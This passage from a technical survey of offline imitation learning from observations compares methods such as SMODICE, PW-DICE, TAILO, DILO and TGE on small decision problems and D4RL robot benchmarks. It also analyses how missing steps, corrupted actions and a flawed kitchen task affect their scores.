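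The misleading cue can be the learner's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see a short history instead of a single view. Recorded actions tend to repeat, so such a policy can predict most of them by repeating the previous one. Suppose an operator reaches for ten steps, pauses for ten and pulls for ten. A rule that repeats the last action correctly predicts 27 of the 29 actions after the first, but a robot that runs this rule never stops reaching. Memory would let a policy learn how long to pause at the drawer handle, but it also lets the policy learn this shortcut.

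De Haan and colleagues deal with the problem by training policies for many possible sets of causes, then testing them to find the right set. They validated the method in simple synthetic settings. It needs interventions in the environment, which the offline setting rules out. The method in the copycat work can train from recordings alone because the misleading cue is known in advance.

Other remedies use different information. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and hides observations that appear to mislead the learner. On two simple simulated control tasks, it came close to a policy for which the researchers had removed the misleading observations by hand. It doesn't query the expert during training, but it can't be applied to a single fixed recording, whose starting state can't be changed. *GABRIL* (2025) uses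 records of where the human demonstrator looked, which are direct evidence of whether the person was watching the cup or the bowl. An earlier method, OREO, uses neither varied starting states nor gaze data. It randomly hides whole objects from the image during training, so the policy can't depend on any one of them. *GABRIL* reports that adding gaze data to OREO improves it.

Learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned rewards from people's comparisons between pairs of runs. The rewards depended on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

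Unlabelled recordings can reduce this confusion or add to it. If every old recording has the bowl on the far side of the room, a discriminator can separate expert states from the rest by the bowl's position alone, and it may give a high score to any state with a bowl beside a cup. If many recordings show the bowl beside the cup while the arm does something else, the discriminator has to use other features, such as the robot's grip. But if the cup and bowl are together in every demonstration, neither dataset shows whether the operator would still want the cup with the bowl if the bowl were somewhere else.

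## Tests in small decision problems and simulated robots

Demonstrations leave much of a goal undetermined, so researchers usually score a learned policy by the benchmark's hidden reward. These scores are easiest to interpret in problems small enough for a computer to solve exactly.

### Random problems with known answers

In a small problem, a solver can find the exact optimum of each method's objective, so poor neural network training can't explain a bad result. Kim, Lee and colleagues designed such a test for LobsDICE, and Yan and colleagues reused it for PW-DICE. Each randomly generated problem has 20 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. An action can lead to any of four randomly chosen states, and a noise setting controls how predictable the outcome is. The learner always starts in the same state, and the only reward is in a goal state, which the researchers choose to be as hard to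 reach as possible.

The task-agnostic data come from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Yan and colleagues vary the size of each dataset from 10 to 10,000 and repeat every setting with 10 random seeds. The learner estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action led to each state.

They grade the learner in two ways. *Regret* is another name for the imitation gap. The *total variation distance* between occupancies is

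$$\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi, d^E) = \tfrac12\sum_s |d^\pi(s) - d^E(s)|,$$

which is the share of its discounted time that the learner would have to move to other states to match the expert. In the microwave chain, the hesitant policy has a distance of 0.08 from the expert and a regret of about 0.7.

If rewards depend on the state and lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most the distance divided by $1-\gamma$, so a small distance guarantees a small regret. The converse doesn't hold. Only one of the 20 states has a reward, so a learner that reaches it as quickly as the expert, but by a route the expert never takes, has zero regret and a large distance.

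When the expert is a deterministic optimal policy, the two measures broadly agree. PW-DICE has the lowest regret at every dataset size and noise level, and its lead grows with the amount of task-agnostic data. Its occupancy distance is about the same as the other methods' when the task-agnostic dataset is small, and lower when that dataset is large. LobsDICE has high regret.

The original LobsDICE experiment used a different expert, a Boltzmann-rational one, which Yan and colleagues call a *softmax* expert. In these problems every state is a short way from every other, so all four actions are worth nearly the same. This expert therefore chooses almost at random, and its policy is far from optimal. If the action values were 1.00, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, for example, a softmax with $\beta = 1$ would choose them 25.6%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.4% of the time.

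With this expert, the ranking reverses. LobsDICE comes closest to the expert's occupancy, and PW-DICE does poorly. But when PW-DICE has plenty of task-agnostic data, it is the only method with negative regret, meaning it gets more reward than the expert it is supposed to imitate.

Yan and colleagues attribute their method's poor match to its weak penalty for departing from the dataset, which they set to 0.01 or removed. A stronger penalty keeps the learned policy closer to the task-agnostic data. Because those data come from a uniform policy, this helps when the expert is nearly uniform but makes a deterministic expert harder to match.

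This can't be the whole explanation, though. In these problems PW-DICE sets the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes its Wasserstein distance identical to the total variation distance. The version without penalties therefore minimises the same state distance on which it did badly. With perfect estimates it would reach a distance of zero, and also zero regret, because the reward depends only on the state. The negative regret is thus a sign that the imitation failed, presumably through errors in the estimated dynamics or the estimated expert visits. The failure happened to produce more reward than the expert collected, though nothing in the data indicated that this expert could be improved on.

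### Learning from examples of success

Ma and colleagues also tested SMODICE on a small grid where the only expert data is a single goal square. The learner gets 10,000 episodes of random wandering, from which it must learn to reach that square. SMODICE's exact solution spends 91.5% of its discounted time on the goal square and no more than about 1% on any other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a direct route of nine steps would give almost exactly these numbers, since $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$ and each square on the way takes up about 0.01.

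Ma and colleagues' four-direction task extends the same idea to continuous positions and neural networks. A point starts inside a square and has to reach the middle of the left edge. The recordings contain equal numbers of trips to all four edges, so they give plain cloning no basis for favouring the left. The expert data show only the point at the left edge. SMODICE scored 80 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while a version of DemoDICE that Ma and colleagues adapted to work from states alone scored 0.

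SMODICE gave much higher weights to recorded steps on the way to the left edge than to steps elsewhere, as the derivation predicts. The weights also declined along the path. Ma and colleagues suggest that SMODICE has learned to prioritise early steps, where a mistake does more damage.

Discounting could also explain why the weight falls over time. Where a path has no branches, the flow constraint multiplies the learner's occupancy by the discount factor $\gamma$ at each step. Training samples all recorded steps equally, so the weight, which is the ratio of occupancy to sampling frequency, is also multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ma and colleagues used, the weight would fall to 45% of its initial value over 80 steps, whether or not early mistakes were worse than late ones.

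### The standard benchmark

Most comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Four of its robots appear in nearly every paper. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running animal, and Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The learner applies torques to the joints. The hidden reward depends mainly on staying upright and moving forward, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

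Later papers follow the setup used by Ma and colleagues. The expert dataset is one trajectory of 1,000 states from a trained policy, with the actions removed. The task-agnostic dataset mixes up to 200 more expert trajectories with about a million steps of random actions, without labels to distinguish them. For Hopper, 193,430 of the 1.19 million steps, or about one in six, come from the expert.

The last two tasks in the usual set are harder. In AntMaze, the four-legged robot has to get round a U-shaped maze, and many of its recorded attempts end with the robot on its back. In Franka Kitchen, the simulated kitchen arm described earlier has to carry out four jobs, and human operators provided 136,937 steps of task-agnostic data.

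The normalised score is

$$100 \times \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J$ is the return under the hidden reward. A random policy scores 0 and D4RL's reference expert scores 100, but a good policy can score more than 100. Papers usually report the average over three training runs with different random seeds.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, SMODICE was the only method to do well on all six tasks. On the four walking and running robots, it came close to the expert and performed about as well as DemoDICE, which, unlike SMODICE, also had the expert's actions. Ma and colleagues had to write their own version of DemoDICE because its code wasn't public. DemoDICE's performance collapsed on the kitchen task. ORIL failed to learn on some of the robots but beat SMODICE on AntMaze. Behavioural cloning on the whole task-agnostic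 dataset did well on AntMaze and the kitchen task, where much of the data was already good, but did far worse on the datasets with more varied behaviour.

Two years later, PW-DICE matched or beat all its competitors on the four robots. SMODICE with the KL penalty and LobsDICE did reasonably well, while ORIL and plain cloning struggled. The paper reports these results as training curves rather than tables, and the leading methods differed partly in how quickly they reached a similar score.

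Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, report exact figures from five runs per method. Their method, TGE, first trains a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on stretches of 32 recorded steps. It then scores each recorded state by how close the stretch that follows it is to the ten nearest stretches of the demonstration in the network's internal representation. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm, either IQL or ReBRAC in their tests, uses these scores as rewards.

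They also include DILO, which Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*. Sikchi and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained on a few demonstrations overfits, and that its errors build up when a learner treats its output as a reward. DILO learns without a discriminator how much each move from one state to the next helps match the expert over the long run, then clones the recorded actions with weights that depend on this value.

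The table gives the average score over the four robots, calculated from Qu and colleagues' figures. In the first two columns, all the data except the hidden expert trajectories are random. In the last column, all the data come from a mediocre, partly trained policy.

| Method | 200 hidden expert trajectories | 30 hidden expert trajectories | None, mediocre data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 2.8 | 2.2 | 59.8 |
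| SMODICE | 103.4 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| PW-DICE | 107.0 | 81.6 | 69.9 |
| DILO | 106.5 | 90.2 | 62.7 |
| TGE with IQL | 105.7 | 48.9 | 68.9 |
| TGE with ReBRAC | 108.6 | 98.9 | 79.7 |

The expert averages 109.5 on this scale. With 200 hidden trajectories, every method except plain cloning scores close to that, so the standard test no longer distinguishes between those methods. Yan and colleagues had already switched to a version with 40 hidden trajectories for this reason in 2023. With 30 hidden trajectories, the differences between the methods' scores are large.

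The scores with 30 also vary a lot between runs. On Walker2d, SMODICE averaged 17 with a standard deviation of 36, which is roughly what would result if one run in five scored about 85 and the rest scored zero. If a method succeeds in a fifth of runs, all three runs in a three-seed experiment will fail about half the time, so small differences between three-seed averages mean little in the harder settings.

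The reinforcement learning algorithm can matter more than the reward. On HalfCheetah with 30 hidden trajectories, TGE scored 5.8 with IQL and 89.7 with ReBRAC, although both used the same rewards. The ReBRAC version also clones more strongly where TGE's reward is high, so part of the gain may come from weighted cloning.

The methods rank differently again on three tasks with a simulated human-like hand, where the learner must twirl a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. With data from human operators and 30 hidden expert trajectories per task, plain cloning of all the data scored 74, 47 and 42. SMODICE (48, 2 and 0) and PW-DICE (28, 0 and 29) did worse on every task. DILO scored above 90 on all three, as did TGE with at least one of its two algorithms. Expert steps make up more than a third of these datasets, which helps plain cloning. On larger datasets that imitate the human data, DILO scored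 101 on the door task, while the better version of TGE scored 11.

Qu and colleagues ran the older methods with their published settings, most of which came from tests on other tasks. For TGE with ReBRAC, they used three different values of the cloning strength for three groups of datasets. This uneven tuning is common practice and may not have changed the ranking of the methods, but it gives the new method some advantage.

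### How much of the task is finding the expert

In the standard test, the task-agnostic dataset includes 200 complete demonstrations of the task, with actions. A learner that could pick out those trajectories and clone them wouldn't need to combine pieces of different recordings or work out how to recover from a mistake.

To test where SMODICE's performance comes from, Ma and colleagues set every pseudo-reward to zero and changed nothing else. This version put much less weight on the hidden expert steps relative to the random ones, and it scored much lower. They conclude that SMODICE succeeds because it can pick out the expert data.

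The results of a simpler method point the same way. TAILO, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no value function and no flow constraint. It trains a discriminator, computes the pseudo-reward $R$, and weights each recorded action by the scores of the states that came after it in the same recording:

$$W(s_i, a_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j \exp\big(\alpha R(s_{i+j})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights favour expert-like states. The last step is weighted cloning, as in SMODICE. TAILO cannot pass credit from one recording to another. In the microwave example, a reach that ended with the arm letting go would earn credit for getting to the handle but none for the open door, whereas SMODICE can connect it to a pull in another recording.

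TAILO did better than SMODICE on all four robots, with both 200 and 40 hidden trajectories, and about as well as the best alternative on the kitchen task and AntMaze. It should have done worse than SMODICE if the benchmark required combining recordings. SMODICE's ability to do this may still be valuable, but these tasks barely test it.

TAILO did much worse when Yan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, so that each weight depended only on the current state. Expert and random trajectories look alike at the start of an episode and differ only later. They also found that without a penalty to keep its output smooth, the discriminator overfitted and performance dropped. This fits the analysis by Li and colleagues, in which extra data help only if the discriminator generalises beyond the demonstrations.

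The last column of the table gives results when the unlabelled data contains no expert trajectories. Cloning the mediocre data scored 59.8, SMODICE scored about 5 points higher, and the best method scored 20 points higher. On HalfCheetah, SMODICE scored 42.4 and plain cloning 41.6, while the expert scored 88.8. The one exception was TGE with ReBRAC on Ant, which scored 118.5 against 85.7 for cloning.

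For some tasks, the learner has access to the expert's actions even though the demonstration omits them. Ma and colleagues took both their AntMaze demonstration and their examples of success from the task-agnostic dataset, where the same states appear with the actions attached. A robot learning from a video of a person opening a microwave doesn't have this help.

### What a score leaves out

A high score on these tasks shows that the learner moves forward and stays upright, but not that it moves the way the expert did. Two walkers with different gaits can get the same score, and a learner that copies the expert's gait but runs slightly slower can score lower than one with a different gait. Yan and colleagues report both regret and occupancy distances for the random problems, but only the score for the simulated robots. The robot benchmark therefore gives little evidence about whether PW-DICE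 matches the expert's visits more closely, which is the aim of its objective.

The score is a fairer measure of the goal, because the benchmark's designers trained the expert on the same reward they use for grading. The test is also easy in one respect, since the robot is graded in the same simulated world that produced the demonstrations. Many wrong goals that fit the demonstrations would lead to the same behaviour there as the intended goal.

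Some learners score higher than their demonstrator. With 200 expert trajectories hidden among mediocre data, TGE with ReBRAC scored 137.9 on Ant under the hidden reward, where the expert scores 130.8. Qu and colleagues suggest that the demonstration may not be the best expert behaviour in the dataset, and that TGE rewards everything that resembles the demonstration. Because better trajectories of a similar kind were available to copy, the higher score doesn't show that TGE inferred a desire for speed.

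### Choosing settings without test runs

An offline learner is meant to learn without trial runs, but researchers who use a simulator can test as many settings as they like and report the best result. A laboratory with a real robot and no reward function can't do this, so it matters how much the results depend on the settings.

SMODICE's performance depends heavily on the choice of divergence. Ma and colleagues use KL for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and $\chi^2$ for everything else. Yan and colleagues, testing with 40 hidden trajectories, found KL much better on those three robots and $\chi^2$ better on Ant and the kitchen task.

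Part of the reason is how sharply each divergence separates good actions from bad. Suppose the advantage $A$ is 4 for hidden expert steps and 0 for random ones, and there are five random steps for every expert step. Under $\chi^2$ the weights are 5 and 1, so the expert steps receive only half the total weight. Under KL the ratio is $e^4 \approx 55$ to 1, and the expert steps receive 92%. Yan and colleagues also found that the learned policy was too random when they tried $\chi^2$ in PW-DICE.

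The exponential weights under KL let a few badly estimated advantages dominate training. An advantage wrongly estimated at 10 gets a weight of about 22,000, compared with 11 under $\chi^2$. Ma and colleagues attribute DemoDICE's collapse in the kitchen to such numerical instability. The kitchen data contain no random steps, so a sharp filter is less necessary there. The difference may also come partly from SMODICE's use of half the $\chi^2$ divergence, which invalidates its upper bound. Restoring the full divergence improved the score considerably on Walker2d and made little difference on the other robots.

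Ma and colleagues suggest choosing between the two divergences from recorded data alone, by starting to train the policy with each and rejecting a divergence if the cloning loss jumps at the start. Expert behaviour is usually less varied than random behaviour and therefore easier to fit, so a rising loss suggests that the weights favour the wrong data. In the cases they show, which are those where the two divergences' scores differed most, the version with the rising loss always did worse.

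The rule relies on the bad data being more varied than the good data. If most of a laboratory's old recordings show an arm resting beside the microwave, a learner that learns only to rest will have a very low loss but never open the door. The test also covers only a choice between two options, on datasets built from expert and random behaviour.

Other settings have no comparable check. PW-DICE's two penalty weights worked over a fairly wide range, but some combinations failed, and its published settings for the kitchen differ from those for the other tasks. TAILO uses nearly the same settings throughout, with a lower discount factor for the shorter tasks. Lowering it too far causes failures because credit from the end of a trajectory no longer reaches the beginning. Qu and colleagues varied TGE's number of neighbours from 1 to 20 and its distance scale fifty-fold on two tasks, and the scores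 changed by no more than about two points. These results are encouraging, but the researchers obtained them by running the policies and measuring the hidden reward.

### The ceiling in the kitchen task

In the experiments with TAILO, no method scored above 60 on Franka Kitchen. The reason turned out to be a mistake in the test. The environment scores four jobs at 25 points each, and the demonstration shows a different set of four:

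| Position | Jobs in the demonstration | Jobs the environment scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the microwave | Open the microwave |
| 2 | Move the kettle | Move the kettle |
| 3 | Turn on the light | Turn on the bottom burner |
| 4 | Slide the cabinet open | Turn on the light |

Yan and colleagues found the mismatch in the setup they took from SMODICE. They count the demonstration as expert for only the first two jobs, so a perfect copy would score 50. If the light also counted despite coming at a different point in the order, the copy would score 75. Either way, a learner gets no credit for opening the cabinet and loses marks for leaving the burner off, as the demonstrator did, so it could raise its score by imitating the demonstrator less closely.

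The mismatch may also have made the discriminator's scores useless. The demonstration and the task-agnostic data come from different versions of the kitchen, which set different entries of the recorded state to zero depending on which jobs are on the list. A discriminator could therefore use those entries to tell the two datasets apart perfectly, whatever the arm was doing. It would then give nearly the same low score to every task-agnostic state, making weighted cloning close to plain cloning. That would fit the strong performance of plain cloning on this task, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

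Yan and colleagues repeated the test with the environment that matches the demonstration. This corrected the list of jobs but introduced a new mismatch: the task-agnostic data now had different entries set to zero from the states the robot encountered when it ran. TAILO and plain cloning still worked, but all the other methods they tried failed.

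## Tests with narrow, incomplete or misleading unlabelled data

The standard benchmark's unlabelled data is unusually convenient. The recordings have no gaps and include 200 complete expert runs with correct actions. A laboratory's archive is likely to have missing steps and few recordings of the task done well. A faulty log may also pair the right movements with the wrong commands, and the demonstration may come from a different robot. Several groups have reproduced these problems in simulation, mostly by degrading the unlabelled data and leaving the demonstration unchanged.

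### Missing steps

Yan and colleagues deleted one recorded step in every 20, 10, 5, 3 or 2 from the data for the four walking and running robots. TAILO, their own method, remained largely stable even with half the steps gone. SMODICE and LobsDICE often collapsed because their value functions diverged. Some runs ended in a numerical error, and Yan and colleagues scored those as zero from that point on.

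The divergence comes from the loss that determines $V$ in SMODICE, in which each recorded step contributes a term $\exp[R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)]$. States rarely repeat in a robot's continuous state space, so a state in the middle of an intact recording enters this loss exactly twice, as $s'$ in the step that reaches it and as $s$ in the step that leaves it. Raising its value increases the first term and decreases the second, so a finite value minimises their sum.

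Now suppose a recording runs through states $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4$, but the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ is missing. The data then contain a transition into $s_2$ but none out of it, so the loss keeps falling as $V(s_2)$ goes to minus infinity. They contain a transition out of $s_3$ but none into it, so the loss also keeps falling as $V(s_3)$ goes to plus infinity.

In both cases the neighbouring step loses its weight. The advantages of the step into $s_2$ and the step out of $s_3$ go to minus infinity, even if both steps belong to a perfect expert run. In an intact trajectory, only the last state has no recorded exit. Deleting one step in 20 creates about 50 more such states in every 1,000 steps. Yan and colleagues point out that LobsDICE and DemoDICE share the problem because their losses have the same form.

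In practice, a neural network can't set each state's value independently. Similar states get similar values, so intact steps nearby can keep $V$ from diverging where steps are missing. This makes the failures erratic. In the two Walker2d runs that Yan and colleagues plot, $V$ diverged with one step in five missing but stayed finite with one in three missing. When they trained with larger batches, which update the data points more evenly, SMODICE failed more severely as more steps went missing.

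The obvious repairs also have problems. Joining $s_1$ directly to $s_3$ teaches the learner that one command has the effect of two. Treating $s_2$ as the end of the recording may teach it to stop halfway to the microwave. A second model could predict the missing command from the states before and after it, but this doesn't work if two or more steps in a row are missing.

TAILO avoids the problem because it has no flow constraint. Each action's weight is a discounted sum over the states that follow it in the same recording, so a missing step only removes one term from a long sum. With $\gamma = 0.998$, the sum effectively covers about 500 steps. When a recording ends, TAILO repeats its last state. If a randomly controlled Hopper falls over after 20 steps, the fallen state accounts for 96% of the total discount in the first action's weight, so starting from a normal position adds little to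 that weight.

Yan and colleagues also removed most of the demonstration, keeping about 100 of its 1,000 states. They tested five splits, ranging from the first 100 states plus the last one to the first state plus the last 100. TAILO often did about as well as with the whole demonstration, while SMODICE and LobsDICE were unstable. The cause must be different here, since the demonstration affects SMODICE only through the discriminator. A missing middle section looks like states the expert avoided. If the first 90 states and the last 10 remain, a method that matches state visits will aim to spend 90% of its time in those early states.

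This second test is probably easier than it sounds. Hopper's recorded state leaves out the distance travelled, so the expert's states roughly repeat with every hop, and 100 of them may show most of what the other 900 would. A demonstration of opening a microwave doesn't repeat in this way, so if the missing section included pulling the door, the rest of the demonstration wouldn't show it.

### Few good recordings

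A second experiment reduced the number of hidden expert trajectories from 200 to 40, which lowered the share of expert steps in the task-agnostic data from one in six to about one in 26. Weighted cloning needs much sharper weights to compensate. If the advantage is again 4 for expert steps and 0 for random ones, going from five to 25 random steps per expert step reduces the expert steps' share of the total weight from 92% to 69% under the KL penalty and from 50% to 17% under the $\chi^2$ penalty.

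The discriminator also has a problem with its labels. SMODICE's discriminator treats all task-agnostic data as non-expert, including the hidden expert runs. TAILO instead uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from known positive examples and a mixture of unknown composition. If a share $\eta$ of the mixture is expert-like, then the classifier's average loss on the true negatives can be worked out by subtraction, which gives the training loss

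$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}[-\log c(s)] + \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_O}[-\log(1-c(s))] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}[-\log(1-c(s))]\Big),$$

where $D_E$ is the expert dataset and $D_O$ the task-agnostic one. The second term estimates a loss that can't be negative, and the maximum stops the network from overfitting by pushing the estimate below zero. (Yan and colleagues print the terms inside the maximum with the opposite sign, which would make the maximum zero. Their explanation implies the version given here.) They set $\eta$ to 0.2, about five times the true share in this test, and found that the exact value mattered little.

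In a second round of training, TAILO ranks whole recordings by their average score under the first classifier, treats the lowest 80% as safely non-expert, and trains the final discriminator to separate those from the demonstration. Yan and colleagues rank whole recordings because an irrelevant one should score low from start to finish. They don't pick out "safe" positives, since a recording with one useful stretch may have an unremarkable average. The same reasoning suggests a risk for the kitchen laboratory if most of its useful material consists of short fragments in otherwise irrelevant recordings. Many of those fragments would fall in the lowest 80% and train the discriminator as counterexamples.

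With 40 hidden trajectories, TAILO beat LobsDICE and ORIL as well as SMODICE. When Yan and colleagues swapped the parts of TAILO and ORIL one at a time, replacing ORIL's reinforcement learning with the simple sum of later scores made the most difference. The classifier mattered less. Both methods use positive-unlabelled learning, and the choice of positive-unlabelled technique made the least difference, although removing this kind of learning altogether hurt TAILO badly in some tests.

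*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* takes a different approach to diluted data, which is to loosen DemoDICE's penalty for departing from the dataset. The paper's method, RelaxDICE, removes the penalty as long as

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)} \le \beta$$

everywhere, where $d^U$ is the occupancy of the supplementary data. In other words, the learner may use any recorded state-action pair up to $\beta$ times as often as the dataset does. In the earlier example, where the expert picks $a$ 90% of the time and the dataset 10%, the largest ratio is 9, so with $\beta = 9$ the expert's own behaviour incurs no penalty and the learner can match it exactly. RelaxDICE sets $\beta$ automatically from the largest ratios that its discriminator estimates.

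The experiments mixed expert and random steps in four proportions. Both methods had one demonstration with actions. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the four robots, calculated from the paper's results.

| Expert steps per 100 random steps | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoDICE | 77 | 54 | 34 | 20 |
| RelaxDICE | 80 | 65 | 43 | 30 |

RelaxDICE's lead grows as the unlabelled data get worse, but both methods lose well over half their score. Cloning the demonstration alone gave an average score of 5, so adding even the most diluted data improved the results.

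The paper attributes RelaxDICE's advantage to its looser penalty, but that can only be part of the explanation. DemoDICE ran with a penalty weight of $\alpha = 0.05$, which, with exact occupancies, would shift the learner in the worked example only from 90% to 88%. Errors in the estimated ratios and values probably matter more. The penalty does matter at higher settings, since DemoDICE's scores on the two robots tested fell sharply as $\alpha$ rose from 0.05 to 0.5. RelaxDICE's scores stayed roughly flat, which is useful for a laboratory that can't tune $\alpha$ with test runs.

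### Right states, wrong actions

Random recordings are fairly easy to reject because a randomly controlled robot soon reaches states the expert never visits. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* describes a harder test, in which the bad data contain the expert's own states. The learner gets one demonstration with actions and 15 more expert trajectories. In five of the 15, random numbers replace the recorded actions. A real log might look like this if the motor commands were corrupted but the position sensors worked.

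For comparison, the paper also uses an easier dataset, the *full replay* data, which contains all one million steps that a reinforcement learning agent took while learning the task. The agent became good quickly, so much of this data is close to expert level.

The table compares plain cloning, DemoDICE, the discriminator-weighted cloning of Xu and colleagues (DWBC), and ISW-BC, the importance-weighted cloning whose theory an earlier section described. "Smoothing" means a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs. Scores are averages over the four robots.

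| Method | Noisy expert data | Full replay data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstration alone | 38 | 38 |
| Cloning everything | 35 | 92 |
| DemoDICE, no smoothing | 31 | 66 |
| DemoDICE, moderate smoothing | 40 | 94 |
| DemoDICE, strong smoothing | 49 | 94 |
| DWBC | 62 | 44 |
| ISW-BC, no smoothing | 30 | 6 |
| ISW-BC, moderate smoothing | 64 | 94 |

DemoDICE and DWBC each do well on only one of the datasets. DemoDICE's value function can't help much with the noisy data because it evaluates an action by the next state in the recording, which is still the expert's next state even when the action has been corrupted. The random action therefore appears to work as well as the correct one, and only the action-dependent part of the pseudo-reward can separate them. SMODICE doesn't have that part. It would give both actions the same weight, even with unlimited data, because the states before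 and after are the same.

DWBC has the opposite weakness. On the full replay data, it scored only slightly above cloning the single demonstration, which suggests that it made little use of a million mostly helpful steps. According to the paper, this is partly because DWBC's discriminator also takes the current policy's output as an input, so the weights DWBC gives the data no longer estimate how much more common an action is in the expert's behaviour than in the dataset.

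ISW-BC's result depends entirely on smoothing. Without it, ISW-BC scored 6, while cloning all the same data scored 92. This agrees with the paper's theorem that the extra data help only if the discriminator generalises beyond the demonstrated pairs.

The effect of the corrupted actions also varied by robot. Cloning all the data scored much higher than cloning the demonstration alone on Ant (65 against 38) and HalfCheetah (51 against 11), but much lower on Hopper (16 against 69) and Walker2d (10 against 34). In a two-dimensional projection of the data, the states of the clean and corrupted trajectories overlap heavily for Hopper and Walker2d but only a little for Ant and HalfCheetah. The paper attributes the difference to this overlap, since wrong actions do harm only in states the expert visits. Balance may also matter. Of the 16 trajectories, 11 have correct actions, and the random actions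 average zero, so a policy that outputs the average recorded action would apply only 69% of the expert's torque, making a robot with one or two legs more likely to fall.

### Little overlap with the expert

If the recordings never show some of the expert's states, the ratio $d^E(s)/d^O(s)$ is infinite there, and SMODICE's derivation breaks down. One remedy is to mix the same unlabelled data into both sides of the comparison. ReCOIL, an earlier method from Sikchi's group, makes the mixture of learner and dataset match the mixture of expert and dataset:

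$$\beta\, d^\pi + (1-\beta)\,d^O \;\approx\; \beta\, d^E + (1-\beta)\,d^O.$$

(This $\beta$ is a mixing share, unrelated to RelaxDICE's limit.) The two sides are equal only when $d^\pi = d^E$, so mixing doesn't pull the ideal solution towards the dataset. If no recording shows an open microwave, the demonstration still makes the right-hand side positive for that state, so the comparison stays finite. However, mixing adds no new information, so if no recording shows a pull that opens the door, the learner can only get that command from the demonstration.

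DILO, a later method by Sikchi and colleagues, applies the same idea when the demonstration has no actions. It learns a score $V(s,s')$ for a move between two states. The loss for this score uses only sequences of three successive states, so it needs neither the expert's actions nor a discriminator. DILO then gets a policy by cloning the recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp(\tau V(s,s'))$, where $\tau$ is a fixed setting.

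This last step again pulls the policy towards the dataset, because the weights multiply the frequencies already in the data. To turn a dataset with 10% $a$ and 90% $b$ into a policy with 90% $a$ and 10% $b$, $a$'s weight must be exactly 81 times $b$'s, and the derivation does not set $\tau$ to give this ratio.

Sikchi and colleagues compared these methods on four kinds of unlabelled data, made by mixing either 200 or 30 expert trajectories with either random data or data from a mediocre, partly trained policy. The table gives averages over the four robots, calculated from their results. ReCOIL had access to the expert's actions, while ORIL, SMODICE and DILO did not.

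| Method | Random, 200 expert | Random, 30 expert | Mediocre, 200 expert | Mediocre, 30 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 10 | 10 | 67 | 60 |
| ORIL | 54 | 24 | 39 | 36 |
| SMODICE | 104 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| DILO | 105 | 93 | 93 | 68 |
| ReCOIL | 96 | 81 | 100 | 82 |

Surprisingly, SMODICE's score is half as high in the third column as in the first, and lower than that of plain cloning, even though both datasets contain 200 hidden expert trajectories and the rest of the data is much better in the third. A mediocre runner probably passes through many of the same states as a good one, so a discriminator that looks at one state at a time has more trouble telling them apart than it has recognising random movement. Laboratories may therefore find recordings of the right task done badly harder to handle than recordings of random behaviour.

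The size of SMODICE's losses is uncertain because Qu and colleagues and Sikchi and colleagues got very different scores from the same tests on the same robots. On Walker2d with random data and 30 expert trajectories, SMODICE scored 17 in Qu's experiments and 107 in Sikchi's. With mediocre data and 200 expert trajectories, it scored 70 in Qu's and 3 in Sikchi's. On HalfCheetah with 30 expert trajectories among random data, SMODICE failed in both groups' experiments, with scores of 3 and 4.

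Sikchi and colleagues also removed expert trajectories from the unlabelled data. They used two simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can, with 50 demonstrations from a skilled operator. The unlabelled data came either from several people or from machine-generated attempts. They compared DILO with SMODICE and BCO. BCO, which estimates the expert's actions from successive states and clones those estimates, never succeeded.

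| Success rate | SMODICE, numerical states | DILO, numerical states | SMODICE, images | DILO, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine data | 41% | 59% | 21% | 76% |
| Lift, human data | 46% | 97% | 40% | 94% |
| Can, machine data | 54% | 53% | 10% | 25% |
| Can, human data | 28% | 64% | 2% | 15% |

SMODICE did worse in every case when learning from images, and Sikchi and colleagues suggest that its discriminator overfits on such large inputs. DILO kept its performance on the lifting task but lost more than half of it on the can task, so avoiding a discriminator, as DILO does, only partly solves the problem.

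TGE, the method of Qu and colleagues, replaces the ratio with a distance. A ratio gives every state outside the expert's range almost the same negligible weight, whether it is a near miss or hopeless. TGE's reward instead falls off gradually with distance:

$$r(s_t) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z_E}\log\left(1+\frac{\|z_t-z_E\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $z_t$ is the network's representation of the stretch that starts at $s_t$, the sum runs over the $m$ nearest stretches of the demonstration and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Stretches at scaled distances of 1, 3 and 9 get rewards of −0.69, −1.39 and −2.30, so the learner can still tell which of two poor recordings is closer to the expert.

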